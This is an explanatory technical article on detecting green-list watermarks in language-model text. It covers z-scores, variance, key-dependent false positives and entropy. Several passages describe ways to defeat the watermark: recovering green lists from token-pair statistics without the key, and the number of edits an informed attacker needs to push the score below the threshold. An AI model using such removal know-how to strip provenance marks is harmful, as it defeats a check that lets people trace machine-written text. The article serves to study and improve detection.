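# Detecting a green-list watermark with a z-test: p-values, variance, text length and green fraction

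## How a green-list watermark works and what its detector tests

A green-list watermark is a statistical pattern in the output of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. As the model writes, a rule based on a secret key repeatedly splits its vocabulary into a green list and a red list and makes the green words more likely to be chosen. The result reads like ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists, count the green words, and test whether there are too many to be plausibly explained by chance. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed the method in January 2023 in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*.

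Watermarks with secret keys are now in commercial use, in part because EU law has required AI providers to mark generated text since August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. OpenAI has its own watermark, textGrain, though OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Neither product uses green lists in the form described below, but green lists are the simplest watermark of this kind, and many of their statistical problems also affect the others.

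### Writing with a green list

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary typically holds at least 50,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the process on the longer text.

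The watermark acts just before the draw. It has three settings: the context width h, the green fraction γ and the bias δ. To produce the next token, the software goes through these steps:

1. Take the last h tokens and feed them, together with the secret key, into a hash function. This is a piece of arithmetic that scrambles its inputs into a number with no visible relation to them, but always the same number for the same inputs.
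2. Use that number as the seed of a pseudorandom number generator.
3. With the generator's output, mark a fraction γ of the vocabulary green. The rest is red.
4. Add δ to the logit of every green token.
5. Apply softmax and draw a token as usual.

Adding δ to a green token's logit multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. If the green tokens together had a probability of 50% before the change, they have 88% after it. If a single red token had 99%, it still has 93%. The watermark therefore affects the choice of token much more when many continuations are plausible than when only one is. Kirchenbauer and colleagues intended this. They start from a "hard" version that bans red tokens, and observe that it could forbid "Obama" after "Barack".

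*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander et al., 2025) describes a simple hash that treats the key and all tokens as whole numbers. It multiplies the key, the candidate for the next token and each of the h context tokens by large prime numbers, with a different prime for each place in the context so that their order matters. It then adds the products, scrambles the digits of the sum and rescales the result to a number between 0 and 1. The candidate is green if that number is below γ. Because the hash includes the candidate, a program can look up one token's colour without building the whole green list.

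### How many preceding tokens to hash

With h = 0, every position in every text uses the same green list. Fernandez and colleagues avoided this setting because they found that it broke the assumptions of the test and often led to degenerate text. With h = 1, the setting in the original experiments, the list depends only on the previous token. An attacker can then collect a lot of watermarked text, count which tokens tend to follow "the", and recover part of the green list for "the" without the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that recovering every list by brute force requires submitting |V|^(1+h) tokens to the detector, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion tokens at h = 1 and 125 trillion at h = 2.

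A wider context makes the watermark more secret but also more fragile, because replacing one token can change that token's colour and also redraws the lists for the next h positions. At h = 5 and γ = 0.5, replacing one green token therefore turns about 2.5 of the following tokens red. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested h = 2 or 3 as a compromise. Context width also affects false accusations, though this was recognised later.

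### What the detector needs

Detection repeats steps 1 to 3. For each token of a suspect text, the detector hashes the h tokens before it with the key, rebuilds the green list and checks whether the token is on it. It skips the first h tokens because they don't have h tokens before them. This gives T, the number of scored tokens, and K, the number of those that are green. The detector needs the key, the hash function and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It doesn't compute logits, so it needs neither the model nor the prompt.

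This means detection takes little compute, and in principle a social media platform could run it without the model owner's help. But sharing the key is risky, because anyone who has it can also see which tokens to replace to remove the watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore describe a private mode, in which the provider keeps the key on its own servers and answers queries. Even then, the provider has to watch for users who submit many small variants of one text.

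### The null hypothesis, the p-value and two kinds of error

A text without a watermark also contains green tokens, about γT of them, so the detector has to test whether K is surprisingly high. This requires a null hypothesis, a default assumption used to calculate how likely different values of K are. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the null hypothesis that the text "is generated with no knowledge of the red list rule". With a secret key, this means that a person or model produced the text without knowledge of the key or the lists.

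"Not watermarked" covers human writing in every language and the output of every other model, and nobody can write down a probability distribution for all of that. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* that the key makes such a distribution unnecessary. If the green lists are random and independent of the text, each scored token is green with probability γ, whoever wrote it.

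The watermark can only raise the green count, so the test is one-sided, and a shortage of green tokens is not evidence of a watermark. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a green count at least as high as the one observed. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of 65 green tokens out of 100 with γ = 0.5. The p-value is then about 0.0018, the probability that a fair coin comes up heads at least 65 times in 100 tosses. Many detectors first convert the count into a z-score by subtracting γT and dividing by the count's standard deviation, then approximate the p-value with the normal distribution.

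The operator picks a threshold, say 1%, and flags every text whose p-value is at or below it. The false positive rate, α, is the share of unwatermarked texts that the test flags. If the p-values are right, α is no larger than the threshold. The power is the share of watermarked texts that the test flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag. A stricter threshold lowers α and raises the miss rate. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector flags about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a false positive target of 1%, so its miss rate is about 20%.

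### What the p-value leaves open

Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate their test with a passage of 36 tokens. The detector found 28 green tokens, where 9 would be expected by chance. The p-value is 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which they say leaves them "extremely certain that this text is machine generated". That certainty does not follow from the p-value alone. The p-value is the probability of a count at least this high if the text has no watermark. The probability that a text with such a count has no watermark also depends on how common watermarked texts were to begin with.

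At ordinary thresholds, the share of flags that are wrong can be much larger than the false positive rate. Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a power of 80%. If 500 of the essays carry the watermark, the detector flags 400 of them along with 95 of the other 9,500, so about one flag in five is wrong. If only 100 carry it, the detector flags 80 of them and 99 of the other 9,900, so most of the flags are wrong even though the false positive rate and power are the same.

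A high p-value does not show that a person wrote the text, because the null hypothesis also holds for text from a model that has no watermark or uses a different key. Anthropic acknowledges that its own detector cannot confirm human authorship or identify text from another company's AI, and that short passages give it little evidence. The company adds that a positive result cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

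### A random key or a random text

A p-value is a probability, so something in the calculation has to be random. This can be either the key or the text, and the choice determines what a false positive rate of 1% means.

One way to analyse the test is to treat the text as fixed and the key as drawn at random after the text was written. Each distinct combination of context and token in the text is then green with probability γ, and with a good hash function the colours of different combinations are practically independent. If the detector counts each repeated combination only once, K behaves like the number of heads in T tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability γ. The simple formulas therefore require no assumption about the author, the language or the subject. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) keeps the suspect text fixed and draws a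 batch of random keys to judge how unusual the text's match with the real key is. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) likewise proves a bound on false positives for every fixed collection of text, with the key as the only source of randomness.

But a provider draws one key and uses it for every text. People under suspicion need to know how many innocent texts that key flags, and the random-key calculation bounds only the average over all the keys the provider might have drawn. *AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) shows how weak that guarantee can be, using a deliberately contrived watermark. The key sorts the vocabulary at random into a hundred classes, and the detector flags any text whose last token is in class one. For any given text, one key in a hundred raises a false alarm, so the average false positive rate is 1%. Under some keys, however, the full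 stop lands in class one, and the detector flags most human writing because most texts end with a full stop.

Green-list detectors add up evidence from many tokens, which makes them far less erratic than this, but their false positive rate still varies with the key. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, call a test marginally valid if its false positive rate is within the limit on average over keys, and conditionally valid if it is within the limit for the key in use. They drew 1,000 keys for a green-list watermark with h = 1 and tested each on up to 10,000 unwatermarked documents from each of 12 collections, at a threshold of 1%. Averaged over keys, the false positive rate was at most 0.90% on every collection. On the worst collection, though, the detector flagged more than 1.5% of the documents with 14.7% of the keys.

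Common word pairs cause this. A few tokens such as "the" and "of" precede a large share of the tokens in English text. If a key puts many common nouns on the green list used after "the", it raises the green count of nearly every document. Counting repeated pairs only once per document doesn't help, because the same pairs recur across documents. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) notes the same problem with its own test, which is exact over a random key but not for a fixed key and a fixed body of text. With a context of four tokens, any one context is rare, so the problem shrinks. In a simplified detector, Dao and colleagues saw the share of bad keys fall from 11.8% to zero on ordinary web text, but only from 8.1% to 1.6% on Python code, where long stretches such as licence notices recur from file to file.

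Even a small bias in the green share can greatly raise the false positive rate on long texts. Fernandez and colleagues mention a key that moves the green share of natural writing from 0.5 to 0.505. Over 1,000 tokens, that adds 5 green tokens on average, against a standard deviation of about 16. If the tokens are otherwise independent, a nominal 1% false positive rate becomes roughly 2%. Over 100,000 tokens, the surplus is 500 against a standard deviation of 158, and the same z-score threshold would flag about 80% of unwatermarked texts.

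Their remedy was to try 50 keys on unwatermarked samples and keep the one that performed best. Another is to set the threshold for the chosen key from a sample of human text. Dao and colleagues found that this works as long as later texts resemble the sample. When they set thresholds on web text and applied them to other material, the share of bad green-list keys reached 23.8% on the worst collection, higher than with no adjustment.

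They and Gloaguen and colleagues both favour a cruder fix that needs no sample. By Markov's inequality, if the false positive rate averages at most t over all keys, then at most a share t/a of the keys can have a rate above a, because a larger share would push the average above t. Running the test at a threshold of 0.0025% instead of 1% guarantees that no more than 0.5% of keys have a false positive rate above 0.5%, whatever people write. For green-list texts of 1,000 tokens, Dao and colleagues found that this lowered power from 99.8% to 99.3%. Shorter texts lose more power because they contain less evidence.

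## The z-score and its variance as proposed in January 2023

Kirchenbauer and colleagues turn the green count K into a z-score with a textbook method, the one-proportion z-test, which also serves to check whether a coin is fair. They first state it for the hard watermark with half the vocabulary green, where z = 2(K − T/2)/√T, and then for any green fraction:

z = (K − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unwatermarked text, which is roughly the size of a typical chance fluctuation. Its derivation shows which assumptions the test needs.

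### The colour of one token

Let X be 1 if a scored token is green and 0 if it is red, so that K is the sum of T such indicators. Under the null hypothesis, each X equals 1 with probability γ, even though some words are far more common than others, because word frequency does not affect which words are on the list. Suppose a writer follows "of" with "the" 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% over thousands of words. A random list contains each of these words, including "the", with probability γ, so the chance that the next token is green is 0.3γ + 0.7γ = γ. Any other set of frequencies gives the same answer, because it also adds up to 1.

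Statisticians call a quantity pivotal if its distribution under the null hypothesis is known even when the distribution of the data is not. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) applies the term to this indicator.

The mean of X is γ. The variance of X, the average squared distance from the mean, equals the mean of X² minus γ². Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, X² equals X, and the variance is γ − γ² = γ(1−γ). That is 0.25 when γ = 0.5 and 0.1875 when γ = 0.25.

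### Adding up the tokens

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so K has mean γT whether or not the tokens' colours are related. But the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair, and the covariance of two tokens is positive if they tend to have the same colour. The z-score sets all of these covariances to zero, which leaves a variance of Tγ(1−γ).

The variance formula assumes that the tokens' colours are independent. A text of 200 tokens contains 19,900 pairs, so an average correlation of only 0.005 between two tokens' colours would make the variance of K almost twice what the formula gives.

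Wang and colleagues justify the zeros by assuming that the green lists are independent of one another and of the text. In their proof, they hold the whole text fixed and reveal the lists one at a time. Whatever the colours of the earlier tokens, the next list is a fresh draw and contains its token with probability γ. The probability of any sequence of colours is therefore a product, with a factor of γ for each green token and 1−γ for each red one. This means that K follows the binomial distribution, the coin-toss distribution described earlier.

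Real green lists only approximate independent colouring. A repeated n-gram, meaning a context and token that occur together more than once, gets the same colour every time. This creates positive covariance, which the formula leaves out.

A watermark could also work by making the colours of tokens depend on one another. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* that any departure from independent colours with mean γ is detectable in principle, and their example measures whether neighbouring tokens tend to share a colour. If a watermark created this tendency without adding green tokens, the average z-score would stay at zero, so the January 2023 test would detect it poorly. For an ordinary green-list watermark, the green-token count is the natural statistic to test. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark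 Detection* studies tests that compare the whole distribution of token scores with the expected one. It leaves green lists out of its experiments because those tests reduce to the original count when a score can only be 0 or 1.

### From the count to a p-value

The last step uses the central limit theorem, which says that a sum of many independent contributions of similar size follows the bell-shaped normal curve approximately. If K is approximately normal, then z is approximately standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The p-value is then

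p ≈ 1 − Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The normal curve enters only here. The mean and variance of K don't depend on it.

Take a text with 200 scored tokens, a green fraction of 0.25 and 80 green tokens:

1. The expected count is 0.25 × 200 = 50.
2. The variance is 200 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5, so the standard deviation is 6.12.
3. The surplus is 80 − 50 = 30, so z = 30/6.12 = 4.90.
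4. The normal p-value is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly one in two million.

The standard deviation in step 2 uses γ = 0.25, even though 40% of the tokens in this text are green, because a p-value is a probability under the null hypothesis, where the green rate is γ. This gives a standard deviation of 6.12. Using 0.4 instead would raise it to 6.93 and lower z to 4.33.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate their method with two passages that have very different z-scores. The passage without a watermark has 15 green tokens out of 56, where 14 were expected, and a z-score of 0.31. Its p-value is 0.38, so a score at least this high would be unremarkable. The watermarked passage has 28 green tokens out of 36, for which the formula gives z = 7.3, slightly less than the 7.4 printed in the paper.

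To test the normal approximation, Wang and colleagues compared the z-scores of short unwatermarked texts, mostly of 50 tokens, with the standard normal distribution and found a close match, with minor deviations in the tails. A strict threshold lies in the tail, so small deviations there matter more than a good fit in the middle, and exact binomial p-values avoid this problem.

### The threshold of 4 and the ceiling on z

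Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4. Under the normal approximation, the false positive rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 32,000 unwatermarked texts. A 200-token text needs at least 129 green tokens to cross this threshold when γ = 0.5, and at least 75 when γ = 0.25.

Very short texts cannot reach it at all. The count is at most T, and putting K = T into the formula gives the highest possible score:

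z ≤ (T − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)) = √(T(1−γ)/γ)

With γ = 0.5, the maximum score is √T, so a text needs at least 16 tokens, all green, to reach a score of 4, or 17 if the detector requires a score strictly above 4. With γ = 0.25, the maximum is √(3T), and six green tokens are enough. A smaller green fraction raises the maximum because each token is less likely to be green by chance. But the normal approximation is inaccurate for so few tokens. The exact probability of six green tokens out of six is 1 in 4,096, about 22 times the p-value from the normal approximation.

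The hard watermark always reaches the maximum z-score for the text's length, because it never produces a red token. It can therefore mark any text of at least 16 tokens when γ = 0.5, though this sometimes greatly reduces quality. The soft watermark allows red tokens, so its scores stay below the maximum and it usually needs more text.

The same formula shows how much editing the watermark in a long text can survive. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider an attacker who changes 200 of 1,000 tokens written with the hard watermark, γ = 0.5 and h = 1. Each change can turn both the new token and the one after it red, so at worst 400 tokens are red and 600 are green. The z-score is then 2 × (600 − 500)/√1000 = 6.3, still far above the threshold.

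That attacker knows every list and chooses each replacement to lower the score. Someone without the key has only an even chance of turning any affected token red, so the same 200 changes produce about 200 red tokens and the score stays near 19. Even the fully informed attacker has to change 219 tokens to bring the score below 4, and 250, a quarter of the text, to reduce the green count to the level expected by chance.

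### Green lists of random size

The derivation assumed that a token is green with probability γ, without specifying the size of the green list. The main algorithms of January 2023 shuffle the vocabulary and mark exactly γ|V| tokens green. Ceppi and Sanchez (2026), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose in *Flip, Don't Shuffle* to toss a separate biased coin for each token instead. This is much faster because a graphics processor can make all the tosses in parallel. It also makes the size of the list vary.

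Colouring tokens one by one predates Ceppi and Sanchez's paper. The simple hash that compares each candidate's number with γ does this, as does a more elaborate variant in the original paper, which gives each candidate a random bit. Ceppi and Sanchez add a proof that the varying size of the green list does not harm the test.

The size of the green list varies only slightly. For a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and γ = 0.5, the list has 75,968 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 195, or 0.13% of the vocabulary. The paper's figure of 1.28% is ten times too large. Still, extra randomness like this usually adds variance.

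Call the share of the vocabulary that is actually green at one position Γ, with mean γ and standard deviation σ. Given Γ, the token is green with probability Γ, and its indicator has variance Γ(1−Γ). The law of total variance says that the overall variance is the average of this quantity plus the variance of Γ itself:

Var(X) = E[Γ(1−Γ)] + Var(Γ) = (γ − γ² − σ²) + σ² = γ(1−γ)

The two σ² terms cancel, whatever distribution Γ has, because the mean of a variable that can only be 0 or 1 determines its variance. For example, suppose a scheme made a fresh choice at every position, turning the whole vocabulary green with probability γ and red otherwise. The green count in unwatermarked text would still have variance Tγ(1−γ), but the scheme would be useless as a watermark because it could never favour a green token over a red one.

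### Tokens that share a list

So far each position has had its own list. With h = 1, however, "the" may occur ten times in a text with ten different words after it, and all ten words get their colour from the same list. The two constructions then differ. If the list must contain exactly γ|V| tokens and "cat" is green, "dog" is slightly less likely to be green because one of the green places is taken. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the resulting covariance as −γ(1−γ)/(|V|−1). If each token's colour is decided by a separate coin toss, the colours are independent and the covariance is zero.

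*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) derives the exact variance for lists of fixed size, after removing repeated n-grams. If m different tokens follow a context, they contribute m(|V|−m)/(|V|−1) to an "effective length", which is a little less than m. The variance of K is γ(1−γ) times the sum of these contributions. The paper also proves that the corrected z-score approaches a normal distribution as the text grows, as long as no single context accounts for too much of the text. Since the true variance is smaller than Tγ(1−γ), the original formula slightly understates z, which makes the test more conservative.

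The difference is negligible for a real vocabulary. Even if all 200 tokens of the worked example were different and shared one list from a vocabulary of 50,000, the variance would fall by only 0.4%, and z would rise from 4.90 to 4.91. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* had to simulate a vocabulary of 15 tokens to make the discrepancy clearly visible. The January 2023 formula is exact for lists of random size, provided no n-gram repeats, but only approximate for the fixed-size lists it was designed for.

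Measurements on real text also indicate that list size is not the problem. Ceppi and Sanchez scored 4,000 unwatermarked completions of up to 200 tokens from the language model Qwen3-8B. With h = 1, the z-scores had a mean between 0.05 and 0.14 and a standard deviation between 0.97 and 1.04, compared with theoretical values of 0 and 1. Statistical tests rejected an exact standard normal distribution for both shuffled and coin-toss lists. These tests overstate the statistical significance because the completions came from only 500 prompts, and a small shift in the mean may be specific to the one key used.

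The formula was less accurate with a different hash, which combines the candidate token with a context of four tokens. The standard deviation of z was between 1.14 and 1.26, so the variance of the count was up to 59% larger than Tγ(1−γ). In a control experiment that used the same hash function for both kinds of list, the scores were statistically indistinguishable, which again rules out list size as the cause. The researchers attribute the differences between the two systems to the older hash function. Their replacement lowered the standard deviation, but only to 1.14 and 1.16, so much of the excess variance must have another cause.

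### One ratio for the whole text

The σ² term cancels only if the green ratio is drawn afresh and independently at every position. This condition matters for the design in *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023). The design replaces the hash with a small neural network that decides which tokens are green, and trains a second network to recognise the watermark, so that the public can check texts without access to the first. A neural network cannot hold the green ratio at exactly γ, so Liu and colleagues treat the ratio as random, with mean γ and standard deviation σ, and enlarge the variance of the count to Tγ(1−γ) + Tσ².

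The law of total variance, applied to the whole count, shows that this formula is wrong in general. Its first part, the average variance for a given ratio, is T(γ(1−γ) − σ²), and Liu and colleagues leave out the −σ². The second part depends on how the ratio varies:

- If it varies independently from position to position, the second part is Tσ². The total is Tγ(1−γ), and no correction is needed.
- If one random ratio applies to the whole text, every token leans the same way. The expected count is then TΓ, which has variance T²σ², and the total is T(γ(1−γ) − σ²) + T²σ².

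The published formula agrees with the second case only for a text of two tokens. For longer texts, its correction is far too small. Liu and colleagues report that training can keep σ within 0.02 at γ = 0.5, and conclude that Tσ² is nearly negligible. For 200 tokens, Tσ² is only 0.08, compared with a variance of 50. But a shared ratio adds almost 16 to the variance, which raises the standard deviation from 7.07 to 8.12.

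The effect is worse for longer texts, because a shared error grows in proportion to T while independent fluctuations grow in proportion to √T. With these values of γ and σ, the shared error overtakes the independent fluctuations at about 625 tokens. The table assumes that the count is still roughly normal and that the detector still uses the original formula with a threshold of 4, which has a nominal false positive rate of 0.003%.

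| Scored tokens | Standard deviation, independent ratios | Standard deviation, one shared ratio | False positive rate with a shared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.54 | 3.67 | 0.006% |
| 200 | 7.07 | 8.12 | 0.025% |
| 1,000 | 15.81 | 25.49 | 0.65% |

The results in the same paper suggest that at least part of the network's error was shared. The z-scores of human texts clustered around −1 instead of 0. In a text of 200 tokens, a z-score of −1 means seven fewer green tokens than expected, or a green share of about 46.5%. Variation that was independent from one position to the next could not shift the average z-score this way. With two of the three language models, the researchers set the threshold at z = 1. Under the normal curve, 16% of human texts would be flagged at that threshold, but the detector that computed z-scores flagged at most 0.2%.

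In this case the error made human writers less likely to be falsely flagged, but a network with the opposite error would cause too many of them to be flagged. Once a provider has settled on one network, its shared error is a constant shift in the mean, so widening the denominator would not remove it. The natural remedy is again to calibrate on a sample of unwatermarked text, here by replacing γ with the sample's green share.

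A list of exactly the right size can have the same fault. With h = 0, the same list applies to every text, so the test depends on the green share of the words people actually use, not of the whole vocabulary. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* reports a test of 100 keys on 10,000 news passages of 200 tokens each, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. With one fixed list, the detector flagged 17% of the passages under the worst key, even though it counted each distinct token only once and used an exact test. The worst key's rate was 1.7% when the list depended on the previous token, and 1.1% when it depended on the previous two.

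## How many green tokens a watermarked text contains: entropy and the first error rates

The expected number of green tokens depends only on γ and T in unwatermarked text, but in watermarked text it also depends on how much choice the model had at each position. The test's power depends on the expected number in watermarked text, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues had to estimate it to predict how many watermarked texts their detector would miss.

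### The chance of a green token

At any one position, let g be the total probability of the green tokens before the watermark acts. The bias multiplies the odds of green against red by e^δ, from g : (1 − g) to e^δg : (1 − g). The chance of drawing a green token is therefore

e^δg / (1 + (e^δ − 1)g)

With δ = 2, the watermark raises a 10% probability of choosing a green token to 45%, and a 90% probability to 98.5%. It cannot change a probability of 0% or 100%.

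How much g varies between random lists depends on the model's next-token distribution. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the model gives thousands of tokens equal probability. Almost any random list then holds close to half of the probability, and the next token is green 88% of the time. A text of 200 such tokens has 176 green ones on average, which gives a z-score of 10.8.

Now suppose one token has 99% of the probability and the rest is spread thinly over the others. If that token is green, the watermark raises the probability of choosing a green token from 99.5% to 99.9%. If it is red, the watermark raises that probability from 0.5% to 3.6%. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 51.8%. A text of 200 such tokens is therefore expected to have only 3.5 more green tokens than chance, and its expected z-score is 0.5.

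Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and text is low-entropy if the model has little choice about what comes next. Computer code is the usual example. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite the opening of a standard programming loop, where the first few tokens largely determine the others. People and models complete it in much the same way, so a watermark can change little of the text, and any detector has little difference to find between human and model versions.

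The high-entropy value of 88% is also a ceiling on average. As g increases, the chance of a green token rises steeply at first and then flattens, which makes it a concave function of g. Jensen's inequality says that the average value of a concave function is at most its value at the average. Over random lists g averages γ, so the average chance of a green token is at most

c = e^δγ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

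whatever the model's distribution. For δ = 2, c is 0.881 at γ = 0.5 and 0.711 at γ = 0.25. An evenly spread distribution reaches the ceiling because g hardly varies. A single text can exceed it by luck, and the argument only covers software that draws each token at random. It doesn't cover beam search, which develops several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable, and can therefore seek out runs of green tokens.

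### Spike entropy and the 2023 theorem

The calculation so far requires the whole next-token distribution. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted to summarise it in one number, and defined the spike entropy of a distribution with probabilities p₁, p₂, … as

S = Σ pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ), where m = (1−γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

A token with a tiny probability contributes almost all of that probability to the sum, while a token with a large probability contributes a smaller share of it. Spike entropy is therefore lowest, at 1/(1+m), when one token has all the probability, and approaches 1 when the probability is spread over a large vocabulary. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, m is 0.76 and the lowest possible spike entropy is 0.568, so a value of 0.6 is very low.

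Their theorem concerns texts of T tokens whose average spike entropy is at least S*. Write q for c·S*. Then the green count K satisfies

- mean of K ≥ Tq
- variance of K ≤ Tq(1−q)

The bound q on the average green rate ranges from γ, the green rate of unwatermarked text, at the lowest possible spike entropy to the ceiling c at the highest. The table compares q with the actual average green rate for four distributions, at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2.

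| Next-token distribution | Spike entropy | Lower bound on green rate (q) | Actual green rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 99%, the rest spread thinly | 0.574 | 50.6% | 51.8% |
| One token at 80%, the rest spread thinly | 0.697 | 61.4% | 71.8% |
| Two tokens at 50% each | 0.724 | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| Spread evenly over thousands of tokens | 1.000 | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The bound is exact at the top of the table and loose in the middle. Spike entropy does not perfectly rank distributions by green rate, since the second row has a lower spike entropy than the third but a higher green rate.

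The proof of the bound on the mean is short if each token's colour comes from a separate coin toss:

1. Take a token with probability p and suppose that it is green. The watermark raises its probability to e^δp / (1 + (e^δ − 1)g), where g includes p itself.
2. The other tokens share a probability of 1 − p, and on average a fraction γ of it is green. So g averages p + γ(1−p).
3. The expression in step 1 is convex in g, so Jensen's inequality now works in the other direction. Its average is at least its value at the average g.
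4. Multiply by γ, the chance that the token is green in the first place, and add up the results for the whole vocabulary. The sum rearranges into c times the spike entropy.
5. Add up the bounds for all T positions.

Lists of fixed size need one more small step, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues include.

Step 3 weakens the bound most when the bias is large. An infinite bias makes every token green as long as some green token has a nonzero probability. But at γ = 0.5, the theorem's lower bound for a text of nearly certain tokens is only about T/2, however large the bias. Kirchenbauer and colleagues likewise measured that the bound was quite tight for small δ and too low for large δ.

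### When the variance bound holds

The bound on the variance needs a condition that the theorem omits. A token that is green with probability μ contributes μ(1−μ) to the variance, and the published proof replaces μ with its lower bound q. But μ(1−μ) rises until μ = 0.5 and then falls, so this replacement is guaranteed to give an upper bound on the variance only if q is at least 0.5, which means the bound on the mean is at least half of T.

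The variance bound always holds when γ ≥ 0.5, because q is never below γ. It can fail when γ is smaller. For example, if γ = 0.25, δ = 2, and one token has 80% of the probability at each of 200 positions, then q is 0.372 and the theorem limits the variance to 46.7. But the actual green rate is 0.454, which gives a variance of 49.6.

Mao, Wei and colleagues (2024) state the missing condition for a related watermark in *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models*. Their method draws a token from the model's original distribution, without adding a bias, and keeps it if it is green. Otherwise it draws a second token and keeps that one whatever its colour. They replace spike entropy with the Gini index, the chance that two independent draws give different tokens. The expected green count is at least T(γ + γ(1−γ)·Gini), and they claim the matching variance bound only if the factor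 multiplying T is at least 0.5. They note that γ ≥ 0.5 guarantees this.

The omission matters little in practice. The variance of the number of green tokens among T independently coloured tokens cannot exceed T/4, so anyone who chooses a small green fraction can use that limit, which is 50 in the example. The omission also does not affect the 2023 experiment, which used γ = 0.5.

### The first error rates

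For that experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues took news articles from C4, a large collection of web text, and cut off the endings. They had OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, write about 500 continuations of roughly 200 tokens each. They set γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 and used the threshold of z = 4, which requires 129 green tokens in a 200-token text.

The continuations had an average spike entropy of 0.807. The theorem therefore predicts a mean of at least 0.881 × 0.807 × 200 = 142.2 green tokens, with a standard deviation of at most 6.41. The threshold is about 2.2 standard deviations below this mean, which gives a predicted power of 98.6%. The detector flagged 98.4% of the texts and missed about eight.

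The close agreement is partly a coincidence. The texts had 159.5 green tokens on average, 17 more than the bound. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues put this number into the same formula, the predicted miss rate fell to 5.3 × 10⁻⁷, or about one text in two million. The first prediction was right because two errors cancelled out. The bound understated the average green count, and the formula treated every text as if it had average entropy.

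The detector caught all 375 texts in the upper three quarters by spike entropy. It missed about 6% of the remaining 125 or so, which had the lowest spike entropy.

Two examples show how this happens. In one, the model continued an interview with a football player by reproducing the published article almost word for word. Its output without the watermark was nearly identical. The watermarked text had a spike entropy of 0.58, barely above the minimum, and a z-score of −1.13. The other example was an ice hockey report full of dates and times in a fixed format, with a spike entropy of 0.62 and a z-score of 2.40. Kirchenbauer and colleagues observe that most failures seem to involve memorised text or templates like these.

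The watermark is even harder to detect in short factual answers. The same researchers put 50,000 trivia questions to two other models, which answered in about 5 to 10 tokens. The average z-score was 0.40 for one model and 0.26 for the other, compared with almost exactly 0 without the watermark. Answers this short could not have reached a z-score of 4, which takes at least 16 tokens.

The experiment provides much less information about false positives. None of the 500 human-written endings crossed the threshold in this run, but that only rules out false positive rates above about 0.6%. The nominal rate was 0.003%, and even a true rate ten times higher would probably have produced no false positives in a sample this small.

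The sampling temperature may also have strengthened the watermark beyond δ = 2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, so the software divided all logits by 0.7 before applying softmax. If it added the bias before this division, the effective bias was 2/0.7 ≈ 2.9, and the ceiling for 200 tokens was 189 green tokens instead of 176. This would help explain why the five highest z-scores in the experiment were between 11.5 and 12.7, when the ceiling for δ = 2 corresponds to a z-score of 10.8.

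### Why z-scores vary so much between texts

Ceppi and Sanchez made a similar measurement in 2026 with Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, at temperature 1. They generated 500 watermarked completions of up to 200 tokens for each setting. At γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the average z-score was 5.8, whereas the 159.5 green tokens of the 2023 texts correspond to a score of 8.4.

The lower temperature in 2023 may account for some of the difference, but newer and larger models also tend to have lower entropy, which weakens the watermark. Fernandez and colleagues had models of various sizes reword existing passages while adding a watermark. The larger models preserved the meaning better but produced weaker evidence of the watermark, because they were more certain of each next token. Google's Gemma 3 models had such low entropy that the watermark was never strongly detected, even with the smallest model.

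The effect was very large for code, which the researchers tested with a different watermark, Gumbel-max. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and a temperature of 1.4, they detected the watermark in 29% of the working programs from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and in essentially none from one with 70 billion.

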